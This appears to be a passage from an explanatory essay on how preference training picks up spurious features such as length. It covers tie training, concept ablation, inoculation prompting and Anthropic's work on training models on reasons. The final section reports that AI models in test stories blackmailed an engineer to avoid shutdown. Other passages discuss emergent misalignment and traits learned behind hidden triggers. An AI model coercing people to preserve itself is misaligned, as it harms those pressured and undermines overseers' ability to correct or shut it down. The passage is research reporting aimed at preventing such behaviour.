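The solution is v = 0.375 and l = 0.125. If one response is better by 1 unit but the other is longer by 4, the model scores the longer one higher, since 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is more than 0.375. A million more pairs from the same source would leave the averages, and therefore the weights, unchanged.

Preference training gives weight to length because preferred responses are longer on average and because differences in length correlate with differences in value. Removing only one of these causes is not enough. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that cancels the average difference in style by adding pairs with the opposite bias, but acknowledges that this does not remove the correlation.

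The theorem covers less than the phrase "even with flawless data" suggests. The approximation holds only while the model scores the two responses similarly, a condition the example does not fully meet. Without the approximation, the weight on length would slowly shrink to nothing relative to the weight on value if training on these pairs never ended, but real training stops long before that. There is also an important exception when people choose the better response with exactly the probability that the standard preference formula predicts, so that slightly better responses sometimes lose. The two effects then cancel and length gets no weight. The theorem treats this cancellation as a coincidence. Real choices are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, but experiments are needed to measure how much spurious weight this leaves.

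### Pairs of equal value

Moya and colleagues' remedy is tie training. Developers add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, such as length, and label one of each pair the winner at random. In these pairs, the longer response wins half the time, so relying on length makes the model's predictions worse.

In the example, suppose half of the training pairs are now ties whose lengths differ by 2 units. The ties don't affect the first equation, but they add 2² = 4 to the length term in the second:

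5v + l = 2

v + 5l = 0.5

The weight on length falls from 0.125 to about 0.02, while the weight on value rises slightly, to about 0.40. When the spurious features vary equally in every direction, the theory guarantees that their weight shrinks at least by the factor

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² are the average squared spurious differences in ordinary and tied pairs. In this case the factor is 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2, and the actual reduction is slightly larger.

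The researchers tested neural networks separately because these do not have a fixed list of features to reweight. They trained a small network on data with a spurious correlation, then tested it on data with the correlation reversed. Test accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but reached about 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, while properties such as the building's age and the size of the lobby merely correlated with quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own summary, gives these accuracies:

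| Training data | Same correlation in the test | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both tie-trained models had more training data than the first model, but the same amount as each other, so the 10-point gap between them on the reversed test must come from the kind of tie.

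A reader of that summary objected that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset is a kind of cheating. The researchers replied that ties are an especially easy change to make because nobody has to know which spurious features the model uses. If the tied responses differ in a feature, its weight shrinks even if nobody has noticed it. Tie training could therefore be one of the few remedies that work on alien features, but the experiments don't yet show this because the researchers chose the spurious features themselves.

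A harder problem is finding responses that are truly equally good. Suppose quick judgements correlate at 0.8 with true quality and careful ones at 0.95. Training on pairs that careful judges rate as equal can teach a model to ignore features that mislead only quick judges, but not features that also mislead careful ones. The researchers agreed that the method has this limit.

Some ties are also much more useful than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. If the scores differ by m, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is about 0.46 when m is 1 and close to 1 when m is large. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary preferences and then picked the ties on which its scores differed most. With 500 ties, this gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels with the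 correlation reversed, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. In a second task, the safer of two responses usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones, so the model still relied on emojis a good deal.

Whether preference training is more vulnerable to spurious features than other methods depends on the task. A 2025 comparison tested supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), DPO, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The tasks covered maths, following constraints and answering questions about documents, with spurious features in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher percentage. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in maths, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with a lot of context. No method was best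 on every task, so the training method alone does not determine which feature a model learns.

### Removing a concept by hand

If researchers can find the spurious feature inside the model, they may not need counterexamples. Samuel Marks and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a method called SHIFT. Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers broke the underlying language model's activations into features and found the few dozen that most affected the classifier's answers. They then read text that activated each feature, judged which features were irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off.

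Accuracy on balanced data rose from about 62% to 88%, and retraining the classifier without those features raised it to 93%, which matched training on balanced biographies from the start. As with the birds, the model already contained the information it needed, in this case about professions, and human judgement replaced the missing examples. This works only when people can interpret the features, since they would have to guess whether to keep one that matched no human concept.

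In concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, researchers identify directions in a model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task some other way. They stop removing these directions once fine-tuning ends. For models trained on insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers to other questions by a factor of about ten without making the models worse at the training task.

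A model can therefore sometimes learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one, if researchers remove the right directions. Nadaf's similar experiment did not settle whether this was possible, because it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting needs no access to a model's internals. Suppose the training answers are in French and playful, but a developer wants the model to learn only the French. The developer adds "Give a playful response" to every training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. The instruction already accounts for the playful tone, so training puts less pressure on the model to become playful in general. The persona calculation gives the same prediction, since behaviour the user requested is weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

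Tan et al. and Wichers et al. reported in October 2025 that inoculation prompting suppressed unwanted traits while largely preserving the wanted ones. It also reduced emergent misalignment in some cases.

However, the instruction appears in every training example and then disappears, which makes it a perfect spurious feature. The model may simply learn to show everything it was taught, wanted or not, only when the instruction is present. Researchers who repeated and extended seven of these experiments found evidence of this:

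- In tests with pairs of traits such as French and playfulness, a single fixed instruction suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.
- Irrelevant text in the training prompts sometimes worked too. One such prompt clearly reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, although it had nothing to do with code or harm.
- Thousands of different wordings of the instruction, which make it harder to use as a cue, often brought back the wanted trait. In most of the experiments they brought back some of the unwanted trait as well.

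The pattern did not hold when the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. In that case, irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits. Some instructions specified exactly the behaviour in the training data, leaving the model almost nothing to learn, which can look like successful inoculation. The researchers concluded that dependence on context explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but could not say how much. They used fairly small models and ran each condition once.

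The difference matters to developers because a model that learned the bad trait conditionally may show it again after release if a user writes something like the training instruction, whereas a model that never learned it is safe in any conversation. Dubiński and colleagues' warning about hidden triggers applies to the model that learned the trait conditionally.

### Training on reasons

Developers of AI assistants face a larger version of the same ambiguity. If a model learns from examples of good behaviour in fictional dilemmas, the examples fit both "act ethically" and "behave well in this kind of story". Anthropic had found that in such stories, AI models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude.

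Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good answers alone reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while including ethical deliberation in those answers reduced it to 3%.

In another dataset, users faced ethical problems and the assistant gave them careful advice, but the AI faced no dilemmas of its own. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model also did better in the separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds, though this material was also unrelated to the test scenarios.

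The advice data are more informative because they contain no stories about an AI facing shutdown. The model still improved, so it must have learned something broader than a rule such as "don't blackmail anyone in a story about an AI facing shutdown". The reasons themselves may not have caused the improvement, because advice to many different users is also more varied than a set of similar scenarios, and variety alone can prevent a model from learning a narrow habit. The comparison of answers with and without deliberation uses the same scenarios for both, but deliberation also makes the answers longer and may teach the model to think before it acts.

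Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets and found that the effects of some generalise much further than others, while Lindsey described what often happens across many attempts. An improvement from 15% to 3% on one test can be real even if the model behaves differently in situations that the training and audits didn't cover. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, so it doesn't show that training on reasons fails, but it came seven months later from the same company, which could have used the method by then. The experiments are good evidence that explaining the intended concept makes a model more likely to learn it, but much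 weaker evidence that the model will rely on that concept everywhere.
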